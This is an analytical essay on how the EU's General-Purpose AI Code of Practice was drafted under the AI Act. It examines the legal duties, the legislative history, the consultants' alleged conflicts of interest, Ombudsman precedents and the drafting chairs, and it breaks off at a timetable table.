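# The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models: how it was drafted and whether industry captured it

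## What the AI Act requires of model makers and what a code of practice does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in 2024 and 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, sets these companies' duties, and the code describes in much more detail what they can do to meet them. A company that signs the code can point to it when the regulator asks for proof of compliance.

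By August 2025 the code was "at the centre of heated discussions", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025). This was because the Act's duties for model makers are short and general, so much of what the law demands in practice depends on who fills in the detail, and the companies that must obey the rules have an interest in the result.

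### The models and the duties

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, which are products for a particular use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. Because its developer cannot foresee every use, the Act attaches some duties to the model itself. The company that develops the model and places it on the EU market is its provider, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises providers. A separate body, the AI Board, represents the member states.

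Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. In the current text of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must do four things:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
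- give the companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works from data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

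Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the duties to document the model and to inform product makers. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties and no open-source exemption. In the Act, systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are elementary steps of arithmetic. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting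 the capabilities condition, or of learning that it will.

A provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model, although above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

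Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, from the model's development through to its use;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
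- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

Article 55 requires little else. It doesn't list the risks to assess, set a number of days for reporting an incident, or specify whether anyone outside the company must take part in the testing. The word "adequate" is vague enough that a cautious engineer and a hurried one could both think they had complied. There are good reasons for this approach, since detailed rules about a fast-moving technology go out of date, but it leaves a large share of the decisions to a later text.

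### Article 56, step by step

Article 56 governs that later text. It first requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes of practice, taking international approaches into account. It does not require the AI Office to write a code itself, nor does it specify who should.

The rules on participation are also loose, but they favour providers. The AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society organisations, academics, independent experts, companies that build on the models and other industry "may support the process". The wording therefore lets providers claim a closer role than these other groups. Both sentences use "may", however, so the AI Office had wide discretion over whom to involve and on what terms. The independent chairs who did the drafting and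 the hired consultants were the AI Office's own arrangements, and the article mentions neither.

The article is firmer on content. The AI Office and the Board must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The topics include how providers keep their documentation current, how detailed the training summary should be, which systemic risks exist at EU level and where they come from, and how providers should assess and manage those risks in proportion to their severity and probability. A code should state its objectives clearly, contain commitments or measures to reach them, with performance indicators where appropriate, and take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, "including affected persons". Participating companies should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done, with less expected of smaller firms.

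The legislators wanted the code ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, but the drafters finished it more than two months late. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

A finished code then needs an adequacy assessment, the official judgement that it covers the legal duties well enough for providers to rely on it. In the original wording, which SpringLex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* preserves, the AI Office and the Board made this assessment together and published it. That wording also let the Commission go further and "approve" a code, giving it "general validity" across the EU, through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member-state representatives votes.

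The meaning of "general validity" was unclear. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from the drafting period, sets out two defensible readings. On the broad reading, a code with general validity would bind every provider, including those that hadn't signed it, much as the German state can extend a wage agreement to a whole sector so that firms already covered by it are not at a disadvantage. On the narrow reading, the phrase only settled the territory in which a code was valid. If the broad reading was right, a company that helped to write the nominally voluntary code might have been writing binding law for itself and its competitors.

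The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code by implementing act. This amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also made the Commission solely responsible for assessing a code's adequacy, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". Replacing the AI Office with the Commission changes little, because the Act already defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. However, the member states, which make up the Board, used to be joint assessors of a code and are now advisers whose opinion the Commission must weigh heavily but need not follow.

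Once a code exists, the AI Office may invite all providers to adhere to it. Providers of models without systemic risk can adhere to only the parts on Article 53. The Commission and the Board must monitor whether the code achieves its objectives, and the AI Office should encourage its review and adaptation, especially as technical standards emerge. The article sets no interval for reviews, but the Commission has committed in its *General FAQ* to reviewing the 2025 code at least every two years.

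The article ends with a fallback. If a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules for the Article 53 and 55 duties by implementing act. This power survived the 2026 amendment. The deadline seems to apply only to an unfinished code, so a later finding of inadequacy could probably still trigger the power. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, since rules the Commission imposes may well suit them less than rules they helped to shape. It is unclear how strong that reason is, because the Commission has no duty to act and would need support in a committee where every member state has a seat, including the three that had asked for self-regulation.

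### What following the code gives a provider

A provider can answer the regulator in one of three ways.

| Route | What the provider shows | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | It complies with the standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Adequate code of practice | It keeps the code's commitments | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
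| Neither | Its own measures are an adequate alternative | None in advance; the Commission assesses the measures |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one gives a company a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must assume the company obeys the law unless it can show otherwise. Adhering to a code does not shift the burden of proof in this way. It is probably good evidence of compliance, but the Commission weighs it case by case and could in principle find it insufficient. The Act also treats codes as provisional. Providers may rely on them "until a harmonised standard is published", and the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models when the code appeared.

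Commentators have sometimes confused the two. For example, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* treats adherence to an adequate code as a presumption of conformity. Whatever its merits in early 2025, that reading is hard to maintain now. In recital 41 of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council stated that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no such presumption, and that formal approval was therefore unnecessary. Their wording was more favourable in 2024, when they wrote in the Act's preamble that codes should be a "central tool" for compliance (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*).

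Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, although the only procedure that Article 56 called approval no longer exists. According to the same recital, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, which is how the Commission had read the law since the summer of 2025.

The practical benefits of signing are larger than the legal ones. The European Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code, and that they will enjoy "increased trust". If a signatory has not implemented everything straight away, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith and will not necessarily find a breach. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the Commission must also consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million.

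A company that does not sign the code must report to the AI Office the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models throughout a model's life.

The gap analysis makes the code a standard for judging even companies that refused to sign it. If the drafters softened a commitment to win over one reluctant company, they would therefore lower expectations for every company. Any commitment they kept firm would still have some force against companies that didn't sign.

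Signing has a disadvantage, because it gives the regulator specific commitments to check, whereas a non-signatory answers only for the Act's broad terms. Some firms might reasonably expect enforcement to begin with signatories, a risk that *The AI Act's GPAI Code* also raises. Under the Commission's rules, a signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission invites signatories to sign again when the text changes. Each revision therefore reopens the question of whether the large providers will stay, and their consent matters in a way that no other participant's does.

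### Where the instrument came from

Neither the Commission, the Council nor the European Parliament initially proposed codes of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for such models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council, where the member-state governments sit, proposed extending the requirements for high-risk systems to "general purpose AI systems" once the Commission had adopted an implementing act. The Parliament wanted the law itself to set the obligations for what it called foundation models. It also suggested a regular dialogue between the AI Office and developers about best practices for self-governance, which perhaps loosely resembles a code.

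The two institutions and the Commission then negotiated in closed meetings called trilogues. In autumn 2023 they were working towards tiered rules that would be stricter for the most powerful models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the stricter tier would have included attempts to break a model's safeguards before release and outside audits afterwards. By 10 November, Euractiv (2023) was reporting that French opposition, with German and Italian support, had put the entire law at risk.

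On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report that Inquirer Technology ran as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI because the risk lies in how people apply it rather than in the technology. Developers would publish "model cards", documents describing a model's capabilities and limits. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but they might follow systematic breaches of the code and a proper study of what had gone wrong. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the governments tied the scheme to the principles that the G7 group of industrial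 countries had agreed in its Hiroshima process.

Parliament reacted badly to the joint paper, which one of its officials, speaking anonymously to Euractiv, called "a declaration of war". Three days before the paper, Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, had said that negotiators could break the deadlock by leaving foundation models to a future AI body and to implementing acts, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario". The compromises that followed roughly amounted to delegation. On 19 November, a day after the joint paper, the Commission circulated a text that kept the tiers and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk. A later text, which the Council of the EU (2023) described in a note to delegations, contained "only very limited obligations" for general-purpose models, together with codes of practice.

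The sequence fits the view that the three governments proposed self-regulation and the Commission turned it into codes of practice, but does not prove it. The negotiators published no record, and the legal compromise appeared only one day after the position paper, so it was presumably already in preparation. Still, the three governments had been objecting for weeks, and the Commission would have known what they wanted.

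The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in *AI Act at risk* (2023) that the three governments had acted under pressure from their domestic AI companies. Verfassungsblog named two of these companies, Aleph Alpha of Germany and Mistral of France. Both sources are commentary from the time, which is weaker evidence than correspondence or minutes. The governments also had their own motives. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology if it wanted to play "in the top AI league". A minister who wants national champions and a company that wants light rules will ask for much the same thing, so it is difficult to tell from outside which of them persuaded the other.

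The three governments also got less than they had asked for. They wanted codes instead of statutory duties, and no sanctions at the start. The final Act imposes statutory duties on every provider and provides for fines and an official assessment of the code. It also lets the Commission write the rules itself if a code fails. The governments did win on some details. Article 55 kept the stricter tier's adversarial testing but contains no express duty to submit to an outside audit, and it left the code to decide whether independent evaluators should examine a model.

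### The code that resulted

The final code has three chapters, written by separate groups. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. The Transparency chapter, which is built around a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter correspond to Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55. No chapter covers the training summary, although Article 56 lists it among the topics for a code. The AI Office wrote the template for that summary itself, and it binds signatories and non-signatories alike. The Commission and the Board judged the code adequate. Companies may sign it chapter by chapter, but they lose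 the benefits of signing for any chapter they leave out. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only Safety and Security, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

### Between self-regulation and co-regulation

Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, while under co-regulation it helps write rules that are backed by a law, which a public authority enforces. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, EU institutions were long suspicious of voluntary codes but gradually accepted them, with a code on hate speech in 2016, one on disinformation in 2018, and codes with a formal role in the EU's data protection and platform laws. The paper considers the data protection codes the closest precedent for the AI code, because both serve mainly to demonstrate compliance with a statute.

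By these definitions the general-purpose code is co-regulation, because the duties exist whether or not a company signs, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaches them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, instead discuss codes and standards as industry self-regulation. They warn that giving providers wide discretion and involving industry in standard-setting could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. The worry has some basis in the law, since Article 55 leaves much to the provider's judgement. But "self-regulation" describes who wrote the code less accurately. Companies or their associations normally draft codes of this kind, whereas independent experts drafted this one and could adopt a rule over the companies' objections, although companies could then decline to sign.

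An arrangement like this is vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A code that suits the companies is captured only if they shifted it in their favour and the public is worse off as a result.

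## Hiring outside consultants to run the drafting

The AI Office first had to decide who would organise the drafting, which caused a dispute a month before the AI Act entered into force. On 2 July 2024, the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that external consultants would manage the process. Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission’s rush to build codes of practice* said providers would be "in the driver's seat". PubAffairs Bruxelles' podcast summary, *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?*, went further, saying that a consulting firm would itself write the codes, with heavy involvement from providers.

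A consultancy could gain some influence over the code either by managing the drafting or by writing the text. In an opinion article for Meer, Irakli Machaidze worried that large consultancies might write rules alongside their business partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI. Machaidze expected the AI Office to approve agendas and methods but otherwise stay out of the work until the final text. The article commented on other people's reporting, so it is weak evidence of what the Commission intended.

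Members of the European Parliament objected more to the providers' role than to the consultants'. A group that included Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, wrote to the Commission in early July. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they feared the Commission would at first involve only providers, letting them "define concrete practices on their own terms". They asked for a process that included civil society, academics and other companies.

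Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, replied that participation would be based on an open call, Bertuzzi (2024) reported on 11 July in *EU’s AI Office to make open call for help*. By 2 August, the Commission had started a public consultation and was opening the drafting to a wider group (ANSA, 2024). The Commission gave applicants until 25 August to apply.

The official plan also gave consultants a smaller role than press reports did. Under the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), independent chairs would write the drafts, and contractors might help with "logistical and administrative tasks, such as consolidating inputs and coordinating stakeholder engagement".

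It is unclear how much effect the objections had. The open call came within weeks of the letter, which suggests the pressure worked. But the early reports described a plan the Commission had not yet announced, and Breton answered so quickly that the Commission may already have been considering something broader. The providers also kept privileged access, since the call promised them their own workshops with the chairs.

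### An existing contract

The Commission hired the consultants through an existing framework contract. Under such a contract, it runs one large tender in advance, selects a few firms or groups of firms, and then orders specific jobs from them as needed. Wavestone, a French consultancy, led the consortium that got the job of supporting the code. The other two members were Intellera, an Italian consultancy, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

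This route is attractive because it is faster than a full tender. The AI Office had nine months to finish the code. In 2019, a full tender for a Commission study of banking rules took seven months from publishing the invitation to signing the contract, according to a timeline from the European Ombudsman (2020).

The framework contract dates from 2022, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns on corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl. It was probably the one listed in DevelopmentAid's *Framework Contract for the Provision of Studies and Related Services*, which gave the European Commission's digital department an "external pool of expertise". A later press report used the same phrase for the code contract, but nobody has confirmed that the framework is the same. The Commission sought up to five contractors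 for the listed framework, with a ceiling of €10 million over four years and bids due by 7 October 2022.

If this was the contract, bidding closed several weeks before ChatGPT was released, so officials checking the bidders' business interests then could not have had a code for general-purpose models in mind. The important check would have come in 2024, when the Commission ordered the work on the code from firms it already knew. Wavestone and CEPS had worked for the same department under an earlier framework contract, which ran from 2019 to 2023, according to CEPS's *Framework contracts*.

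### What the consultants did

Most public information about the consortium's work comes from people who dealt with it and spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. They said that the consultants managed relations with participants, handled external communications and prepared meetings by collecting questions and input. The consultants also, they said, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. They did not mention the consultants writing the code itself.

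The organisations involved have disclosed almost nothing more. Wavestone refused to describe its tasks to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing "a right to privacy with regard to our customers". Intellera and CEPS did not answer, and the Commission had not replied by the time the investigation came out, which Euronews (2025) dates to 30 April 2025.

In December 2025 Mateus Carvalho, who was researching public participation in EU policy, asked the Commission for documents describing the tasks of Intellera and Wavestone, along with participant lists and written comments. The Commission missed its extended deadline of 29 January 2026, and on 10 February it proposed that Carvalho cut the whole request to 15 documents. Carvalho replied that this limit had no specific basis in EU law. The correspondence is on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents.

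The exchange did establish that the Commission holds about eight documents on the consultants' work, including the contract, an inception report, a final report, and reports on the state of play, the deliverables and the "Progress of the Chapters". The last title suggests that the consortium followed the text chapter by chapter, which is closer to drafting than booking meetings is, but it doesn't show that the consortium wrote any of the text. The Commission later sent three messages with 17 attachments in total. It is unclear from the correspondence whether these included the contract or the reports.

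Summarising comments is the task that deserves most attention. Suppose forty publishers ask for a stronger copyright measure and three providers ask for a weaker one. The summariser could accurately write that forty-three respondents wanted changes, that opinion was divided, or that a large majority wanted more protection. A chair who read only the summary would draw different conclusions from each version. The summariser also decides which technical objections to keep in full and which to reduce to half a sentence.

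The volume of comments made this work important. By AsktheEU's approximate count, Carvalho's request covered 427 submissions to the consultation before drafting began and roughly 1,000 feedback forms on the three drafts. The true total may be higher, because Carvalho asked for the separate forms from only one of the four working groups. Participants had two weeks to comment on each draft. The chairs were unpaid and had other jobs, so they would have had good reason to rely on summaries.

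This shows that the consultants could have influenced the text, but not that they did. Corporate Europe Observatory did not allege that any summary was slanted, and the chairs may have read many of the original submissions. If the Commission published both the summaries and the submissions, anyone could compare them to check for slant.

### The alleged conflicts of interest

Wavestone's ties to Microsoft are the best documented. In 2023 the firm announced that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. It won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, while supporting the AI Office. Wavestone had also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business. All three companies were reportedly invited to the provider workshops.

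Earlier press reports had said that Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act but had no model providers among its clients. This could be strictly true, since a company whose products Wavestone helps install may be its partner rather than its client. But the difference matters little here, because Wavestone earns money by installing Copilot and so benefits when it sells well.

Intellera's ties to technology companies come through its owner, Accenture. Accenture, a much larger consultancy, bought Intellera in April 2024, a few months before work on the code began. In early 2025 Accenture described itself as "a key partner" to technology companies including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The purchase came after the 2022 tender, so no declaration Intellera made for that tender could have covered it.

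CEPS takes membership fees from companies that make AI products, though it sells none itself. Its corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, so these five would together bring in at most €150,000. Membership lets them join the think tank's policy task forces and comment on what it should study. The fees are small for the companies and probably not decisive for a think tank with many members, but it is awkward for an organisation to give companies a say in its research priorities while it helps to regulate them.

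It is unclear whether these interests would favour a stricter or a weaker code. A consultancy that installs AI products would lose business if strict rules delayed their release in Europe. But if it also sells advice on complying with the AI Act, long and complicated rules would bring it more work. Consultancies that build on other companies' models would gain from a code that made providers hand over more information. On balance, I expect the partnerships to matter more because they bring in repeat business from a few very large companies, but nobody has published the revenue figures that would settle the question.

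According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how EU institutions spend money, requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interest can affect or endanger its capacity "to perform the contract in an independent, impartial and objective manner". The regulation does not prohibit business ties as such. The framework contract also obliged contractors to take all necessary measures to prevent conflicts. The Commission asked bidders for the code job whether they had a conflict, but their answers are not public.

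Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa who co-wrote a report on conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties do not "necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict. But he also thought that these ties could compromise the consultants, and that the arrangement, while not illegal, might be "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view". He considered it important to know whether the firms had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had accepted those declarations or checked for itself.

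### The complaint to the Ombudsman and its precedents

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions. They planned to file the complaint on 4 June 2025 and said the Commission had still not answered their questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The journalist Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they accused Wavestone and Intellera of having a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. They argued that the Commission should reject any consultancy with "a vested commercial interest". This test is stricter than the Financial Regulation's, which also requires that the interest put the firm's performance at risk.

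No inquiry into the complaint or decision on it is public. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported that in spring 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, named three ongoing inquiries about AI in the EU administration. One concerned gaps between the Act and the code, including on energy reporting, but none concerned the consultants. In an earlier case about a consultancy contract, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry about two months after receiving the complaint. More than a year has passed since this complaint without news of an inquiry, which suggests that it did not lead to a full one, though the reason is unclear.

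The same campaign groups had more success with a later complaint about the Commission's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs Siemens's supervisory board and sits on other company boards. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into his appointment on 10 September 2026, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

#### The BlackRock study

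The closest precedent is the study of banking rules mentioned above. The Commission wanted advice on how to build environmental, social and governance goals into those rules, and it chose BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, from nine bidders. BlackRock had offered to do the work for €280,000, about half of the Commission's estimate of €550,000. Members of the European Parliament and civil society groups complained that a company with large investments in banks and fossil fuels should not help design rules that would affect both.

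The Commission replied that the work was technical, that BlackRock would have "very little discretion" in summarising its findings, and that the study was only one of many sources. BlackRock had also promised an information barrier between its consultants and its investment managers. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, accepted almost none of this. She found that BlackRock did have some discretion in summarising and presenting its findings, and that its policy preferences could conceivably influence how it did so. Even if an information barrier stopped staff from passing on documents, they would still know their employer's general interests.

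O'Reilly accepted that every bidder has a legitimate interest in building a reputation that will win it more work, but said that a bidder with money in the market the rules will affect also has a reason to influence the result. She thought BlackRock's low price should have prompted the Commission to ask whether the company's real aim was to gain influence and inside knowledge.

Even so, O'Reilly did not find maladministration. The Commission should have been more rigorous, but the Financial Regulation's provisions on conflicts were "too vague to be helpful" in such a case. Under EU case law, officials can exclude a bidder only over a real conflict, not a hypothetical one. She suggested clearer guidance for staff and possibly a change in the law.

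The decision helps the complainants in the AI case in one important respect, because O'Reilly refused to treat summarising as harmless technical work. Their case is weaker than the BlackRock one in two ways. BlackRock was going to write the study itself, whereas the AI consultants supplied material to independent authors. BlackRock also managed investments in the affected industries, while Wavestone and Accenture mainly sell services that depend on the affected companies' products. But the banking study was an early step towards possible rules, while the code became a way to demonstrate compliance within weeks of its publication, so there would have been less time to notice a slanted summary.

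#### The merger study

In February 2022 the Commission hired a competition law consultancy to study whether the Commission's past predictions about mergers had come true. A civil society organisation and a member of the European Parliament complained that the firm had helped large companies get their mergers approved. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in June 2023, and the Commission ended the contract with effect from 28 August because the study "might be perceived as biased". According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns about conflicts* (2023), ending the contract removed the need to rule on whether a conflict had existed.

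In August 2022, the Commission rewrote its internal guidance to define "professional conflicting interests", the official term for business interests that clash with a contract, and to set clear conditions for rejecting a bidder. Staff could ask bidders for more information and had to judge whether any proposed safeguards were adequate. The Commission had also proposed changing the Financial Regulation to include an explicit ground for rejection and a formal declaration by bidders that they had no such interests. The European Ombudsman welcomed the changes but warned that they would work only if staff applied them critically.

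When the Commission ordered the work on the code in 2024, it could therefore no longer blame a lack of guidance, as it could in the BlackRock case. It had also shown that it would end a contract over how the work might look, even without proof of bias. This makes its silence about the AI consultants harder to excuse. It may have examined their ties carefully and found them acceptable, but it has not published any such assessment.

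The merger case also shows that the remedy is slow. The Commission ended that contract 18 months after awarding it, about twice the time planned for drafting the entire code. The complaint about the AI consultants came only five weeks before the Commission published the final text, after the consultants had handled comments on all three drafts.

### Choices for the next code

The Commission could use its own staff, especially to summarise comments, where a consultant has the most influence over the text. The workload looks manageable. At half an hour per document, one official could read the roughly 1,400 documents in about 18 working weeks, so a team of six would need three weeks. Long technical submissions would take more time, and the comments arrive in bursts, so other work would suffer. Officials also have preferences, since the Commission wants a code that providers will sign. But they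 answer to the public in a way that a consultancy does not, and they should have no income from Microsoft.

A stricter exclusion rule would address the conflict directly, for example by barring any firm that has sold services for a model provider or taken its membership fees in the past three years. All three members of the 2024 consortium would probably have failed this test. Many of their competitors would probably have failed too, because large consultancies routinely install the products of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The remaining bidders might be universities and small firms with little experience of managing a process with a thousand participants, and rejected firms could go to court and argue that their conflict was hypothetical. A narrower rule would be more practical. It would let firms with such ties organise meetings and send out documents, but not handle the comments. This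 would require a second contract and some extra coordination.

The easiest change would be to publish contractors' declarations of interest. The European AI Office required candidates for chair to declare their interests and warned them that it might publish the declarations of those it appointed. It could ask the same of its contractors. Some firms would object that their client lists are confidential, as Wavestone in effect did, but they would need to declare only their ties to the companies that the code regulates. Disclosure would not remove a conflict of interest and might deter a few bidders, but it would let participants object in the first weeks of drafting, when the Commission could still replace a contractor without losing the work.

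I would prefer officials to summarise the comments and contractors to do the rest under published declarations. The Commission could write these conditions into its next tender. It has promised to review the code by mid-2027, and if the framework contract was the one with bids due in October 2022, that contract's four-year term will have ended, or nearly ended, by then, so the Commission would need a new contract anyway.

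## Appointing the authors and giving participants access

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a public consultation on the code and a call for people who wanted to help draft it. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals qualified, and they formed the Plenary, which met only online.

The Plenary had four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and how providers manage risk internally. Participants could join as many groups as they liked. The chairs would write a draft, discuss it with the working groups, hold separate workshops with providers, collect written comments and then revise the draft. The plan was for three rounds of this and a final text in April 2025.

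### The 13 chairs

Applicants to be chairs had to show expertise, independence, and the ability to run such a process. The European AI Office ruled out anyone with a financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. The Office also considered geographical diversity and gender balance, according to the official announcement of 30 September, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted with a short biography of each appointee.

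| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (transparency), Alexander Peukert (copyright) | Rishi Bommasani (transparency), Céline Castets-Renard (copyright) |
| Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

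Most of them worked at universities or non-profit institutes. Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who shared the 2018 Turing Award, was the best known. Peukert is a professor of law in Frankfurt who had chaired the European Copyright Society, and Schaake was a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both helped build the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The group had strong expertise in the safety of advanced models and included two copyright specialists. It had less expertise in discrimination and media freedom, although Ziosi had studied algorithmic bias and Castets-Renard works on technology and human rights.

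The academic Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, passed on a concern that "regulatory amateurs", many of them now or formerly paid by companies hostile to EU digital rules, were bypassing the EU's normal procedures. If the remark was about the chairs, their biographies give it little support. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Oliver had held unnamed jobs in industry, but the biographies list none of the 13 as a current employee of a provider. Short official biographies would not mention research grants, consulting fees or shares, but the candidates' declarations of interest should.

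The rules set no waiting period for someone who had just left a provider, or for a chair who wanted to join one afterwards. The posts were unpaid, though the AI Office warned of weekly work and "intensive working periods" until April 2025, and drafting continued until July. Chairs therefore needed income from elsewhere, presumably from a university or institute in most cases, and people without such an employer would have found it hard to apply.

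The chairs were not entirely independent of the Commission either. The Commission appointed them, and they developed the list of systemic risks from the AI Office's proposal.

### Who could join, and how many did

Foreign companies could join more easily than foreign campaign groups. A US provider with no business in the EU could join by showing "genuine steps" towards offering a model there. A civil society or rights-holder organisation needed a physical presence in the EU, a legitimate interest in the code, and evidence that it represented a wider group. The AI Office reasoned that the Act governs the EU's internal market and so affects such organisations only if they are present there. It advised organisations that spoke only for themselves to work through a representative body. Academics could live anywhere and took part as individuals, but they had to prove their expertise.

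Corporate Europe Observatory put the number of approved organisations at nearly 400. Most of the other participants were therefore probably individual academics and experts.

Some accounts give 1,400 participants instead of 1,000. The larger figure comes from a message of thanks that the AI Office sent to participants on the day the code came out, in which it counted more than 1,400 "stakeholders involved in the drafting process". CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, posted the message online as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. On the same day the Commission told the press that "over 1,000 stakeholders" had contributed (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The AI Office did not explain the difference. It may have added the 427 consultation submissions to the nearly 1,000 people in the Plenary, which gives roughly the right total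 but double-counts anyone who did both. Late joiners, national officials and observers could also account for some of the gap. The lower figure is safer for the drafting itself.

According to the message, there were also 18 working-group meetings and plenaries, and the three drafts drew more than 1,600 feedback responses. The first draft drew 354 written submissions. For the second, the Commission holds about 229 general forms and 150 forms for the working group on risk assessment. For the third, it holds about 158 and 107. Forms for the other working groups presumably make up most of the rest. Part of the fall in general forms from 354 to about 158 must come from the AI Office's decision to collect comments by working group, though fatigue may also have contributed.

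### The timetable

The AI Office kept a tentative timeline on the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and announced further dates with each draft.

| Date | Open to all participants | For providers only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Consultation and call for participants open | |
| 30 September | First plenary | |
| 23 October | | First workshop with the chairs |
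| 14 November | First draft; working groups 18–21 November, plenary 22 November, comments due 28 November | Further workshop |
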